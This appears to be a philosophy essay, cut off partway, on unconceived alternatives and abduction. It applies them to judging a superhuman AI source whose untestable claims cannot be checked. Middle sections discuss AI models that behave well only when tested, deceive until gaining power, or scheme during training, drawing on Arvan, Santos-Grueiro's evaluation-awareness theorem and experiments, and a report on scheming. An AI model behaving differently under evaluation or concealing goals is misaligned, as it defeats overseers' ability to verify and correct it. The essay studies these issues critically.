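# Unconceived alternatives and the limits of human evaluators' imagination

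## Success as evidence for claims nobody can check

Scientists usually accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than any rival they have considered. This is a good reason only if they considered the true explanation. Philosophers of science call this the problem of unconceived alternatives. An unconceived alternative is a rival that fits the present evidence about as well as the accepted theory but that nobody has yet thought of. In 2006, the philosopher Kyle Stanford used the history of science to argue that present theories probably have such rivals.

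People judging an AI system that is better at some subject than every human expert face a similar difficulty. They can confirm that the system is right in the cases they can check. Whether they should trust its answers in other cases depends on why it was right, and they can weigh only the explanations they think of.

### A thousand right answers

Suppose chemists ask an AI system 1,000 questions about which product a reaction will give, how much of it, or at what temperature a compound will break down. They settle every question by experiment, and the system is right every time, including on questions that leading specialists got wrong. The system then makes claims about reactions that nobody can yet test. It claims that two compounds now stored side by side in many warehouses will form a poisonous gas after forty years, and that a catalyst nobody knows how to make would produce ammonia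 cheaply at room temperature.

The AI system is the *source* of these claims, and the chemists who must decide how far to believe it are the *evaluators*. Because it outperforms the best human chemists, it is a *superhuman source*. Its 1,000 confirmed answers are *checked claims*. What it claims about the gas and the catalyst are *unchecked claims*. Most people would feel some pull towards believing them, and the reasoning behind that pull runs roughly like this:

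1. The source was right on all 1,000 checked claims.
2. Something must explain this, and luck is far too improbable.
3. The best explanation is that the source knows chemistry and reports what it knows.
4. So the source probably does know chemistry and report what it knows.
5. A source like that will usually be right about untested reactions too.
6. So its claims about the gas and the catalyst are probably true.

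The evaluators need an explanation of the source's success because statistics alone supports only a limited conclusion. A source that erred on three questions in every thousand would have about a one-in-twenty chance of answering 1,000 questions without a mistake. If the chemists drew their questions at random from some large pool, they can be fairly confident that the source's error rate on that pool is below 0.3%. But the pool held only questions that a laboratory can settle, which excluded those about the gas and the catalyst, and success on the pool gives no error rate for claims outside it.

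Philosophers call the move from "this is the best explanation" to "this is probably true" abduction, or inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) distinguishes it from ordinary induction, which appeals only to observed frequencies. In its opening example, two friends have had a terrible row, someone sees them jogging together, and you conclude that they have made up. Everyday trust in what people say may rest on the same kind of inference. The philosopher Jonathan Adler argued in 1994 that when someone tells you something, the best explanation is normally that they believe it for responsible reasons and intend you to believe it too.

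Adler's explanation and the chemists' both depend on the source being competent and candid. A source could pass the test without being competent to judge a new reaction if it had memorised published answers, or without being candid if it answered truthfully only where it expected someone to check. Step 5 also implicitly assumes that "knows chemistry" includes knowledge of catalysts that nobody has made.

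### The same inference in science

Philosophers of science have spent decades on an argument of this shape. Scientific realism is the view that our best scientific theories are true or approximately true about both observable and unobservable things, and that they give us knowledge of a world that exists independently of what anyone thinks about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* counts planets and platypuses as observable, because a person could perceive them with the unaided senses in good conditions, and proteins and protons as unobservable.

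Lyons, in *Scientific Realism* (2025), introduces the realist's reasons for believing in things like protons with an example from Bas van Fraassen, who opposes realism. If you hear scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet at midnight, and your cheese disappears, you infer that a mouse has moved in. Realists think physicists reason the same way when they infer from the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, that light consists of photons.

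A more ambitious version starts from the success of whole theories. J. J. C. Smart argued in the 1960s that if there were no electrons, the behaviour of the instruments that seem to detect them would be a cosmic coincidence. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that without realism the success of science would be a miracle. This closely parallels the case of the chemists. The predictions that experimenters have confirmed correspond to checked claims, and what the theory implies about electrons corresponds to unchecked ones. The parallel is not exact, because a theory cannot choose to be honest about laboratory instruments and deceptive about electrons, so realists need no counterpart to the words "and reports what it knows".

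Antirealists accept that theories succeed but, as Tulodziecki explains in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, they think success justifies believing only that a theory gets the observable phenomena right. Van Fraassen also explains success without appealing to truth. Scientists throw out theories that make bad predictions, so the surviving ones make good predictions. Much the same point applies to AI. Developers who keep adjusting a system until it answers checkable questions correctly will end up with a system that does so, however it performs on questions nobody can check.

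Jarrett Leplin's reply to van Fraassen, which Pizzochero (2025) reports in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, is that filtering out unsuccessful theories explains why scientists have successful ones, but not what makes a particular theory succeed. That seems right, but the feature that makes a theory succeed need not be its truth. Pizzochero's example is Paul Drude's 1900 theory of metals, which treated the electrons in a metal as a classical gas. It accounted well for the fact that, at a given temperature, the ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity is nearly the same for different metals. Drude was badly wrong about how the electrons behave, but his large errors happened to cancel.

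Base rates raise another objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on realism describes a medical test that never misses a disease but also comes out positive for one healthy person in ten. If one person in a thousand has the disease, testing a thousand people will produce about 101 positive results, only one of them from someone who is ill. Success may be like a positive result. To interpret a perfect score, the chemists would need some idea of how many AI systems know chemistry and report what they know, and how often the other systems also get perfect scores. John Worrall has replied, on behalf of realists, that the objection works only against a misleading probabilistic version of their argument. He may be right, but the chemists still need at least a rough probability before they tell anyone to empty a warehouse.

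### Ruling out causes

People often decide which explanation is best by *eliminative inference*, which means accepting one explanation because the others under consideration have been ruled out. Suppose a car will not start, and a mechanic thinks of four possible causes: a flat battery, a corroded cable, a faulty ignition switch and a dead starter motor. The battery is charged, the cables are clean, and the switch works, so the mechanic replaces the starter motor. The car still will not start, because the chip in the key has failed and the anti-theft system is cutting off the starter.

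Every test in this story was sound, and so was the logic, which ran "A or B or C or D; not A, not B, not C; therefore D". The mistake was in the first clause, the list of candidates, which was drawn up before any testing began. *Mill's Methods of Induction*, an encyclopedia article on how to find causes by elimination, states that such reasoning needs an additional premise that there is a cause to be found and that it lies within a restricted range of candidates. Careful testing cannot make up for a mistake in that premise. *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026), the abstract of a philosophy talk, describes the familiar worry that elimination only moves the problem to the construction of the list. Van Fraassen calls the result "the best of a bad lot".

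The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts two cases from astronomy. In the nineteenth century, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so astronomers again proposed a hidden planet, which they named Vulcan. But Vulcan did not exist, and the right explanation was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which nobody could have considered at the time.

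The chemists' step 3 is also an eliminative inference. They might list three explanations of the perfect score: luck, memorised answers, and knowledge honestly reported. A thousand questions rule out luck, and the chemists can rule out memorising by writing new questions whose answers have never appeared in print. Knowledge honestly reported is then the only explanation left on the list. But some probability also belongs to what philosophers call the *catch-all hypothesis*, the hypothesis that every explanation listed so far is false, and the more probability it has, the less is left for knowledge honestly reported.

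Elimination can still work well in a garage. Mechanics have seen thousands of cars, so their lists of possible faults are good, and when a list is bad they soon find out because the car does not start. Astronomers could at least point a telescope at the place where Vulcan should have been. The chemists have no such way to correct the unchecked claims, or none for forty years.

### When the evidence fits several answers

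*Underdetermination* occurs when the available evidence supports two or more incompatible theories equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates it with someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. You can be certain that they did not buy six oranges, which would have cost $12, but you can't tell whether they bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, three oranges and four apples, or four oranges and two apples.

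More evidence may settle the question. If you learn that the shopper carried home seven pieces of fruit, only three oranges and four apples fits. The encyclopedia entry calls this kind of underdetermination transient, as opposed to the permanent kind, which no possible evidence could remove. Transient cases can still last a long time. Tulodziecki's example is the dispute over whether light is a stream of particles or a wave, which began in the seventeenth century and took experimenters about a hundred years to resolve.

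The fruit puzzle is easier than the scientific cases in one way, because you can list every possible purchase with arithmetic, while a physicist has no comparable way to list every possible theory. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, made this complaint in the early twentieth century about the debate over whether light is made of particles or waves. Even if an experiment refutes the particle theory, he argued, it doesn't follow that light is a wave, for "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" John Stuart Mill had gone further in *A System of Logic*. He thought that where two conflicting hypotheses account for the known facts, there are probably a thousand more that would do so equally well but that human minds are unfitted to conceive.

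Another comparison in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is with curve fitting. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points on a sheet of graph paper, so adding more points never narrows the choice to one curve. The curves agree at every marked point but can differ anywhere else. According to the entry, choosing a scientific theory is rarely much like fitting a curve, so the mathematics by itself proves nothing about science. Still, the chemists are in a similar position. Every surviving explanation of the source's success agrees on their 1,000 checked answers, just as the curves agree at the marked points, but the explanations can disagree about the gas and the catalyst, which are what the chemists want to know about.

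So the evaluators have a long record of success and an explanation of it that they find convincing, but they can't be sure they have thought of every other explanation. Under some of those other explanations, the unchecked claims would be false. How much belief in those claims does the record justify? And are evaluators of a superhuman source in a worse position than the scientists in Stanford's history, who were at least judging theories devised by people like themselves?

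By late 2026 these had become practical questions. AI systems were solving problems that had defeated experts, and some of their claims in the experimental sciences took much longer to test than to produce. Chemistry has examples of both. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes a benchmark, released in November 2026, that grades AI models on reading molecular structures, interpreting experimental results and choosing which compounds to test next. It is a real test similar to the 1,000 questions. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that the company's system, working with Google's Gemini 4, conceived a new chemical process and validated it in 31 days. That is fast, but it required a purpose-built laboratory and a reaction that a laboratory can run. Elsewhere, testing lags behind prediction. The chemist Jan Jensen often complains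 that computational predictions are seldom tested by experiment. In *Modeling Reaction Feasibility to Identify New Opportunities for Sigmatropic Rearrangements*, Jensen (2026) therefore welcomed a study that used a computer search to pick out 23 promising ways of making natural compounds and then confirmed one of them in the laboratory. People who receive many such predictions from a superhuman source will have to decide whether to act on some of them before anyone has run the experiment.

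## What counts as an unconceived alternative

In the fruit puzzle, if the shopper bought only apples and oranges, the only way to get seven pieces of fruit for $10 was to buy three oranges and four apples. But suppose the shop also sold pears at $1.50 each. Then two oranges, two pears and three apples also make seven pieces and cost $10. For someone who forgot about pears, this purchase is an unconceived alternative. It fits what they know as well as the answer they accepted, it contradicts that answer, and they never thought of it.

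The rival only has to fit the evidence available so far. Looking in the shopper's bag would settle the matter, but people who must decide what to believe before then still have a problem. The rival must also conflict substantially with the accepted theory. Stanford is concerned with radically different rivals, because someone who learns that a constant is slightly off was still nearly right. A rival is unconceived only relative to particular people at a particular time. In the chemists' case, what matters is whether the chemists have thought of it. The AI system may already have done so, but that doesn't help the chemists unless it tells them.

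### Mill, Duhem and Sklar

Mill attributed our failure to think of his thousand further hypotheses to the "want of anything analogous in our experience", in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this view, people build hypotheses from things they have already encountered, so someone who had never seen ripples cross a pond would struggle to think of light as a wave. New experience can then enable people to think of a hypothesis they could not have thought of before. But Mill was guessing at the number, and we cannot tell from his explanation whether a particular theory has such a rival.

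Duhem's example was an experiment by the physicist Foucault that compared the speed of light in air and water. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Physicists took the result to show that light is faster in air. Duhem saw two gaps between this result and the conclusion that light is a wave. First, the failed prediction came from the whole of Newton's optics, so the mistake might lie in some assumption other than the particles. Duhem thought physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's experiment, if they had cared to. Second, light might be neither a wave nor a stream of particles, and this is the gap that matters for unconceived alternatives. Duhem contrasted physics with geometry, where refuting one of two contradictory theorems proves the other because there is no third possibility.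 Physicists now accept a quantum theory of light that differs from both of the theories he considered.

Lawrence Sklar, whom PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, credits with raising the problem in 1975, was interested in how it develops over time. Transient underdetermination is a problem if it keeps coming back, even though more evidence will end each instance. For example, you might rule out the pears and then realize you forgot the plums. The rival can be different each time, as long as there is probably at least one whenever someone has to decide whether to believe a theory.

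In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001), Stanford argued that a rival theory undermines our reasons for believing today's theory if today's evidence supports both equally well, provided that this situation recurs. Other philosophers had been trying to show that every theory has a rival that no possible evidence could separate from it. Stanford argued that they did not need a claim this strong, because the weaker kind of rival does just as much damage if the situation recurs. Whether it recurs is a historical question, and Stanford's case rests on the history of science.

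### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen grants, for the sake of argument, that scientists nearly always rank the true theory first when it is on their list. The probability that their top-ranked theory is true is then the probability that the list contains the true theory, multiplied by the probability that they rank it first if it is there. If those probabilities are 40% and 95%, the top-ranked theory has a 38% chance of being true. Perfect ranking would raise that only to 40%. To believe the top-ranked theory, scientists therefore need a reason other than the ranking to think that the true theory is on the list.

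Some versions of the argument claim more than this. *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection* (2021) gives it the premise that the truth is always more likely to lie among the hypotheses nobody has formulated. That premise is wrong, since a mechanic with thirty years' experience has usually thought of the actual fault. The weaker premise is harder to reject.

The best-known reply is Peter Lipton's *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993), which argues against sceptics who grant scientists considerable powers of reasoning but deny that they can rationally believe a theory. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* (2017) finds two arguments in Lipton's work. One is that scientists can turn any comparison between theories into an absolute verdict. The obvious way to try this is to compare a theory with its own negation, since one of the two must be true and the list therefore can't contain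 only false theories. But "light does not consist of particles" makes no definite predictions, because what it predicts depends on what light does consist of, and that includes possibilities nobody has thought of.

Lipton's other argument is better, and it starts from the point that ranking theories requires background beliefs. A physicist deciding whether Foucault's result counts against the particle theory of light relies on beliefs about mirrors, lenses and motion, and if those are badly wrong, the ranking will be unreliable. So people who rank reliably must have largely true background beliefs. But those beliefs were once new theories themselves, and earlier scientists accepted them because they ranked best among the theories then available. If they are largely true, the true theory must usually have been among the theories those scientists considered. Van Fraassen therefore cannot grant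 that scientists rank reliably and also deny that they tend to think of true theories.

This argument works against someone who thinks scientists are very good at judging theories and very bad at thinking of them. It is much weaker against the doubt that a particular list includes the right explanation. The mechanic in the last section had true beliefs about batteries, cables and switches, and ranked four possible faults correctly, but still didn't think of the chip in the key. Good ranking doesn't always need true background beliefs either. Adams and Leverrier located Neptune with Newton's theory, which is false. Lipton could answer that the theory is close enough to the truth, and for Uranus it was. But astronomers with the same background beliefs went looking for Vulcan, because the right explanation of Mercury's orbit contradicted those beliefs. Largely true background beliefs make people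 likely to think of rival explanations that agree with them, but can make other rivals harder to think of.

*Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* concludes that the most influential replies of this kind do not answer the objection, and that defenders of inference to the best explanation should revise the inference. Davey (2024) offers such a revision in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*. On his version, nobody may infer the best explanation until they have certain justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations. That postpones the inference until fairly late in an inquiry, and Davey argues that bad lots then do not arise. This seems sensible advice for the chemists, who should not conclude anything from the perfect score on the day it comes in. But the new requirement raises the same difficulty, because the chemists now have to justify a belief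 about a set of explanations, some of which may not have occurred to them.

### Overlooked, dismissed or beyond understanding

People can miss a true explanation for different reasons, and one way to tell which reason applies is to imagine someone telling them the explanation. If it had never occurred to them, they immediately see that it is a candidate and start thinking about how to test it. If they had already considered and dismissed it, they say so. If it is beyond human understanding, they can't follow it, however long someone spends explaining it.

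Strictly, an explanation is unconceived only if it never occurred to anyone, but the line between unconceived and dismissed explanations is less sharp than it looks. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* points out that scientists may have the central idea of a theory and reject it because nobody has thought of the further assumptions that would make it work. For example, a mechanic who has never heard that some keys contain chips might consider the key, then dismiss it because it is just a piece of metal. The chip is the unconceived part of the explanation. Telling people to take dismissed ideas more seriously does little good in such a case, because they need the missing assumption.

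Explanations that humans could never understand should be distinguished from those they have not yet thought of. A dog can learn that a certain car journey ends at the vet's, but nobody can explain to it what a vaccination is for. An AI system could conceivably rely on concepts that are similarly beyond humans, and then no human list of explanations for its success would contain the right one. There are two reasons to keep this possibility separate. First, failing to understand an explanation today is weak evidence that humans never could. An eighteenth-century physicist would not have understood a modern textbook on quantum mechanics at first sight, but might have mastered it after years of study. Second, people can often use the predictions of an explanation they do not understand. If an incomprehensible account of the warehouse compounds implied that they would turn blue after a week,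 the chemists could check.

The historical record cannot contain a rival explanation beyond human understanding, because somebody eventually thought of every rival in it. An argument from history can at most support the claim that people are slow to think of some explanations. The claim that some explanations are ones no human could ever grasp requires a further premise.

### Serious and sceptical alternatives

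A simple recipe can produce a rival to any theory, and Andre Kukla gave several in 1996. One rival holds that everything observable will be just as the theory predicts, but the theory is false. Another holds that the world obeys the theory whenever someone is observing it and some other theory the rest of the time. A third holds that powerful beings are manipulating our experience to make the theory look true.

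No experiment can rule these out, but Stanford sets them aside because they are versions of the evil demon, the all-powerful deceiver Descartes imagined in order to doubt everything he could. They bear equally on every belief, including the belief that you had breakfast. If they are the only rivals to the theory of electrons, the theory faces no problem beyond the ancient one of how anyone knows anything.

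Other recipes start from a particular theory and add something undetectable. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed, so each possible speed gives a "rival". Stanford answers that Newtonians should never have had an opinion about the drift. If they leave it out, the rivals disappear, and anyone who had guessed the wrong speed was still right about nearly everything else. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* mention a similar case, in which everything in the universe is steadily shrinking while the physical constants change so that nobody can notice.

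The remaining candidates are *serious alternatives*, rivals that informed people would treat as real competitors if they were shown them. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* considers several ways to decide which rivals are serious. If only rivals that are in fact probable count, the discarded theories of the past don't qualify, and each field has just one example of a serious rival that earlier scientists missed, the theory accepted today. The same is true if today's scientists are the judges. If the scientists of the time are the judges, we have to work out how they would have reacted to a theory they never saw, and they might well have rejected it. We can't make the theory more acceptable by imagining that they also had the later evidence, because with the right imaginary evidence even Descartes' demon would be plausible.

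This is a problem for historians, but less of one for the chemists, who are alive and can be asked. A rival to their explanation of the perfect score is serious if they would take it seriously on the evidence they have now, once someone had properly explained it and the assumptions it needs.

Whether a rival hypothesis is serious depends on whether we know of a way for it to be true, not on its form alone. Kukla, for example, describes a world that obeys a theory only when it is observed. If the theory is about electrons, this is a sceptical alternative, because nothing we know about electrons suggests that they could detect whether they are being observed. But a hypothesis with the same structure is common knowledge in the case of speed cameras, since some motorists obey the limit only where there is a camera. Two recent arguments about AI depend on rivals with this structure.

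### Arvan's infinitely many misaligned functions

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American in January 2025, the University of Tampa philosopher Marcus Arvan argued that aligning AI with human values is impossible. A large language model can receive endlessly many prompts in endlessly many situations, so the number of functions it could have learned, meaning rules that fix what it does in every situation, is effectively infinite. Researchers only ever test a tiny part of this range. Arvan compares a function that always tells humans the truth with one that tells the truth only until it gains power over humanity, at midnight at the start of 2026, and then lies for its own ends. Until that moment, both functions fit all the same data. Because there are infinitely many such misaligned functions, he concludes that no test and no study of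 the model's inner workings can show that it is aligned.

The date has since passed without any AI system gaining power over humanity. People who accepted the argument don't have to give it up, because any later date would work equally well. The philosopher Nelson Goodman used the same construction in 1955. In the encyclopedia's example, all the evidence that donuts are delicious is equally evidence that they are "shmelicious", which means delicious if made and eaten before 2028 and inedible afterwards. You can construct the same kind of alternative to the law of gravity or to your sister's honesty.

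You can also construct a rival hypothesis for Arvan's own proposal. He thinks we can adequately align AI only in the way we get people to behave adequately, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. Yet all the evidence that deterrence works fits equally well with the hypothesis that it will stop working next March.

Infinitely many harmless functions also fit the data, so Arvan is wrong to infer from the number of misaligned functions that misalignment is probable. For every function on which a model starts lying on a certain date, there is another on which it starts giving slightly shorter answers on that date instead. Estimating the probability of misalignment requires some account of how likely training is to produce each function, and the argument from infinity doesn't include one.

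So this part of Arvan's case yields only sceptical alternatives, but the article also contains a better argument. Arvan observes that models give answers they predict will satisfy experimenters, that they sometimes hide their abilities, and that a system with goals we would oppose would have reason to conceal them. He adds that no safety test has placed an AI in real control of critical infrastructure, so researchers have to extrapolate from simulations. An informed person should therefore take seriously the possibility that a model could behave well in tests and badly later. But the support for this possibility comes from observations of what models do, and doesn't depend on how many misaligned functions there are.

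### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a theorem about models that behave differently when tested. He treats each hypothesis about a model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response based on the conversation so far and any cue about whether the model is being tested. The cue might be a standard opening instruction or a typical style of question. A model is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on such a cue. This doesn't require intent, so the definition includes a model that gets sloppy when the familiar formatting is missing.

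The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluators observe behaviour only in a finite set of possible interactions.
2. The hypotheses include some on which the model's behaviour can depend on the cue.
3. Two different hypotheses imply the same behaviour throughout that set and different behaviour somewhere outside it.

Therefore, no test confined to those interactions can distinguish the two hypotheses. The probability of a transcript depends on what the evaluators ask, what cue the model receives and how the model responds. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about the responses in every tested interaction, so they assign the same probability to every transcript and to every score computed from the transcripts, no matter how many transcripts of this kind the evaluators collect.

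The theorem is correct, but assumption 3 is very close to its conclusion. Assumption 3 is that two hypotheses agree on everything the evaluators can observe, and the conclusion is that the evaluators cannot tell them apart by observing. Assumption 2 makes assumption 3 believable but is not otherwise needed in the proof. Since assumption 3 requires only that the two hypotheses differ somewhere, Arvan's function with a date in it satisfies the assumption, and so does a model controlled by Descartes' demon. The theorem therefore covers both serious and sceptical alternatives without distinguishing between them.

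Santos-Grueiro also gives examples, however, and these are more definite than a recipe. In a simulated grid, an agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests, but are there only half the time in real use. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another takes the safe path when it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it does not. Over 100,000 simulated runs each, the agents failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time under test conditions, a negligible difference. In real use, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other failed 48%. The second agent's behavior is easy to understand, and anyone who suspected it could check by removing the guardrails.

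He also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between testing and use. If a model can tell the two apart only through a cue, and the two are equally common, then

V ≤ √(2I)

where V is the largest difference between testing and use in the probability of any kind of response, and I is the amount of information that the cue carries about which is which. If the cue carries no information, V is zero and the model must behave alike in both. A cue that gives the game away completely carries about 0.69 units (in the natural units of information theory), and the formula then allows any difference whatever. To guarantee a difference of at most ten percentage points, the evaluators would have to get I down to 0.005, less than a hundredth of what a perfect cue carries. That is a demanding standard, and for some situations a hopeless one, since really controlling a power grid may differ from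 every simulation of it in ways a capable system could notice. Still, evaluators can look for cues and remove them. No corresponding procedure exists for demons.

So Santos-Grueiro's argument yields a serious alternative, because there is evidence that models can respond to signs of testing, but people have already conceived of that alternative. The theorem allows that there may be others among the hypotheses that fit the tests, but it gives no reason to think that any of them is both serious and unconceived. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that models that pass tests are deceiving anyone, and he regards testing as indispensable.

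### Which functions training favours

The usual reply to both arguments is that training does not pick at random among the functions that fit the data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) illustrates this with functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return one yes-or-no answer. If the right answers are fixed for 100 of the 128 possible input combinations, 2²⁸ functions (about 268 million) still fit perfectly, one for each way of answering the other 28. A learner that chose among these functions at random would do no better than chance on those 28. Neural networks do better when the right function is simple, because they have a built-in bias toward simple functions.

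"Tell the truth" looks simpler than "tell the truth until such-and-such a moment and then lie", so a preference for simpler functions should count against Arvan's functions. Goodman would object that simplicity depends on the language you use, and that "delicious" seems more natural than "shmelicious" only because we are used to it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes a related point about machine learning, where the choice of language is part of the learner's preference. It also questions whether the various mathematical properties researchers call simplicity should be treated as one long-established principle. The question is less open for a neural network than it was for Goodman, because researchers can investigate by experiment how the network's design and training affect which functions it learns easily.

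Nothing ultimately guarantees that the preference is right. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that every learner must favour some functions in advance, because no method does well on most possible functions. It adds that past experience cannot ultimately justify the choice, since learning which preferences work is itself a learning problem. A proof against every possible function is therefore impossible, and this is equally true in the case of donuts.

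Santos-Grueiro answers the reply about training with an experiment. He trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on about 1,500 examples to give one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told it was in real use. It chose the correct label every time on new questions. He infers that neither ordinary training nor a preference for simplicity reliably rules out policies that depend on whether the model is being tested.

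This shows that a network can easily learn to switch, but not that it will when its training doesn't require it. Santos-Grueiro's examples required different answers in the two conditions, so a policy that ignored the announcement would not have fit them. The reply about training concerns a different case, in which a policy that switches and one that doesn't fit the examples equally well, and the network's inductive biases determine which it learns. The switch he trained was also fragile. When he reworded the announcements but kept their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and only one of those was the label for real use.

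One weakness of this reply is that the function training prefers may be a bad one. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that human values involve so many contingent rules and edge cases that a network may settle on something simpler that nearly fits, even if the training data single out perfectly aligned behaviour as the best solution. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, finds it plausible that training selects for simplicity, partly because a simpler procedure leaves more of the network free for other uses, and considers whether this would favour schemers. A preference for simple functions makes it very improbable that a model will be honest until some arbitrary midnight and then lie, but it gives much less protection against an alternative that is simpler than honesty.

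## Stanford's argument from the history of science

Stanford looked to the history of science for evidence that theories have serious rivals nobody has thought of, because neither a count of possible functions nor a theorem about tests can show whether a particular theory has one. If earlier scientists kept accepting the best theory they could think of while missing another that the evidence supported equally well, scientists today are probably doing the same. Stanford sketched this argument, which he called the *new induction*, in 2001 and developed it in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*.

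The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists usually come to accept fundamental theories by eliminative inference.
2. Eliminative inference is reliable only if the people making it have considered all the likely rivals.
3. Past scientists who accepted fundamental theories usually had not considered all the likely rivals.
4. Present scientists are no better at thinking of them all.

Stanford concludes that we should not believe today's fundamental theories, because they probably have unconceived rivals that fit the evidence about as well.

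Stanford uses the word "fundamental" broadly. Magnus (2009) points out in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation* that it covers theories about what matter is made of, the remote history of the Earth, the smallest workings of our bodies and the farthest reaches of the universe. It therefore includes much of biology and geology as well as particle physics. Nobody has the kind of experience with these subjects that lets a mechanic list the usual faults in a car.

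The second premise is a little weaker than Stanford's own condition. He thinks people also need to be reasonably sure that they have considered all the likely rivals, since someone whose list was complete by luck would not be justified in relying on it. The fourth premise rests on the view that human beings are bad at thinking of every possibility when the range of possibilities has no clear boundary. But the argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is a claim about history.

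To support his argument, Stanford takes a theory that scientists once accepted and compares it with a later one. He asks whether the evidence available at the earlier time also supported the later theory, and whether anyone had thought of it yet. He treats the later theory's eventual acceptance as proof that it was a serious alternative.

### Three theories of heredity

Stanford's main case is the study of heredity in the second half of the nineteenth century. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, explains that Stanford wanted a field where rival theories that scientists had missed should be hard to find, and biology seemed less likely to contain them than theoretical physics. Stanford also wanted to study scientists who shared the basic assumptions of modern biology, such as the assumption that living things run on ordinary physical processes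 rather than a special life force.

Charles Darwin needed a theory of heredity because natural selection works only if offspring inherit their parents' features, and he did not know how inheritance worked. In 1868 he proposed *pangenesis*. According to History News Network's description of the theory, every cell in the body sheds tiny particles called gemmules, which spread through the body. Darwin thought gemmules collect in the reproductive organs and then develop in the offspring into parts like the ones they came from.

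The theory held that every part of the body sends out particles that can grow into new parts, which made some sense of a wide range of reported facts. Animals sometimes resemble a grandparent more than either parent. Aphids can reproduce without males. Gardeners reported that a graft could produce a shoot with features of both plants, and that pollen from another variety could alter the mother plant's own tissue as well as its seeds. Many breeders believed that an animal's habits affected its young.

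Darwin assumed that the parent's features produce the child's. In his theory, pangenesis, a mother's nose sheds gemmules that make her daughter's nose. He missed the rival theory that the two noses have a common cause: the mother inherited some material that shaped her own nose and passed the same material on to her daughter, and her nose played no part. Family resemblance supports this theory just as well as it supports pangenesis. *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Stanford, 2006) treats the episode as an example of scientists' repeated failure to conceive of rival theories, as opposed to a failure to appreciate them.

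That may be slightly unfair to Darwin. A younger colleague, who spent more than five years on experiments that all failed, later insisted that Darwin had seen the continuity of hereditary material as a logical possibility and had wanted an experiment to rule it out. If so, Darwin came closer to dismissing this alternative than to overlooking it, though he may have had only the central idea and not the details that would have made it attractive.

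Darwin's cousin Francis Galton tested pangenesis on rabbits. In 1869 he wrote to ask Darwin where to get well-marked breeds such as lop-ears and Angoras. He then transfused blood between breeds. He reasoned that gemmules in the blood should show up in the offspring, but the offspring bred true. Darwin answered that he had never said the gemmules travelled in the blood.

In his own theory, published in the 1870s, Galton called the whole collection of hereditary germs in a newly fertilised egg the *stirp*. He thought that some of the germs develop into the body while others stay dormant and pass to the next generation, which explains how a feature can skip from grandparent to grandchild. Galton had therefore thought of the common cause that Darwin missed. But he assumed that a germ in the right position simply turns into a part of the body. It did not occur to him that a germ's effect might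 depend on which other germs are present, or that hereditary material might direct the building of an organ without becoming part of it, as a recipe directs the baking of a cake.

The German biologist August Weismann had better evidence. By then microscopists had watched cells divide, and Edouard van Beneden had described how egg and sperm cells end up with half the usual hereditary material. Weismann also cut the tails off several generations of mice and found that their young still grew tails, which counted against the idea that changes to a parent's body affect its offspring. He concluded that a special substance, the *germ-plasm*, passes from one generation to the next through the reproductive cells alone.

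Weismann had to explain why a muscle cell differs from a nerve cell if both descend from the same egg. He proposed that the embryo divides its hereditary units among its cells as it grows, until a muscle cell has only the units for muscle. He missed the alternative that every cell keeps a complete set and uses only some of it. Biologists now call this gene regulation, and Muntean (2022), in *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”*, identifies it as the view that Darwin, Galton and Weismann all failed to consider. He adds that the data available to Weismann arguably supported today's molecular genetics as well as Weismann's theory, and that the data that refuted the theory came only in the 1920s.

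Galton found the idea Darwin had missed and then missed the next one, which is the kind of recurrence Stanford's argument depends on. The case is weaker as evidence about well-supported theories. Nobody had seen a gemmule, and Darwin called pangenesis a provisional hypothesis. Weismann's most impressive prediction was that reproductive cells halve their hereditary material, which van Beneden had already observed. The missed rivals fitted the evidence as well as the accepted theories partly because there was so little evidence about mechanisms to fit. A realist who says we should believe theories with a long record of precise predictions can agree with everything Stanford says about heredity in 1875.

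### Motion and gravity

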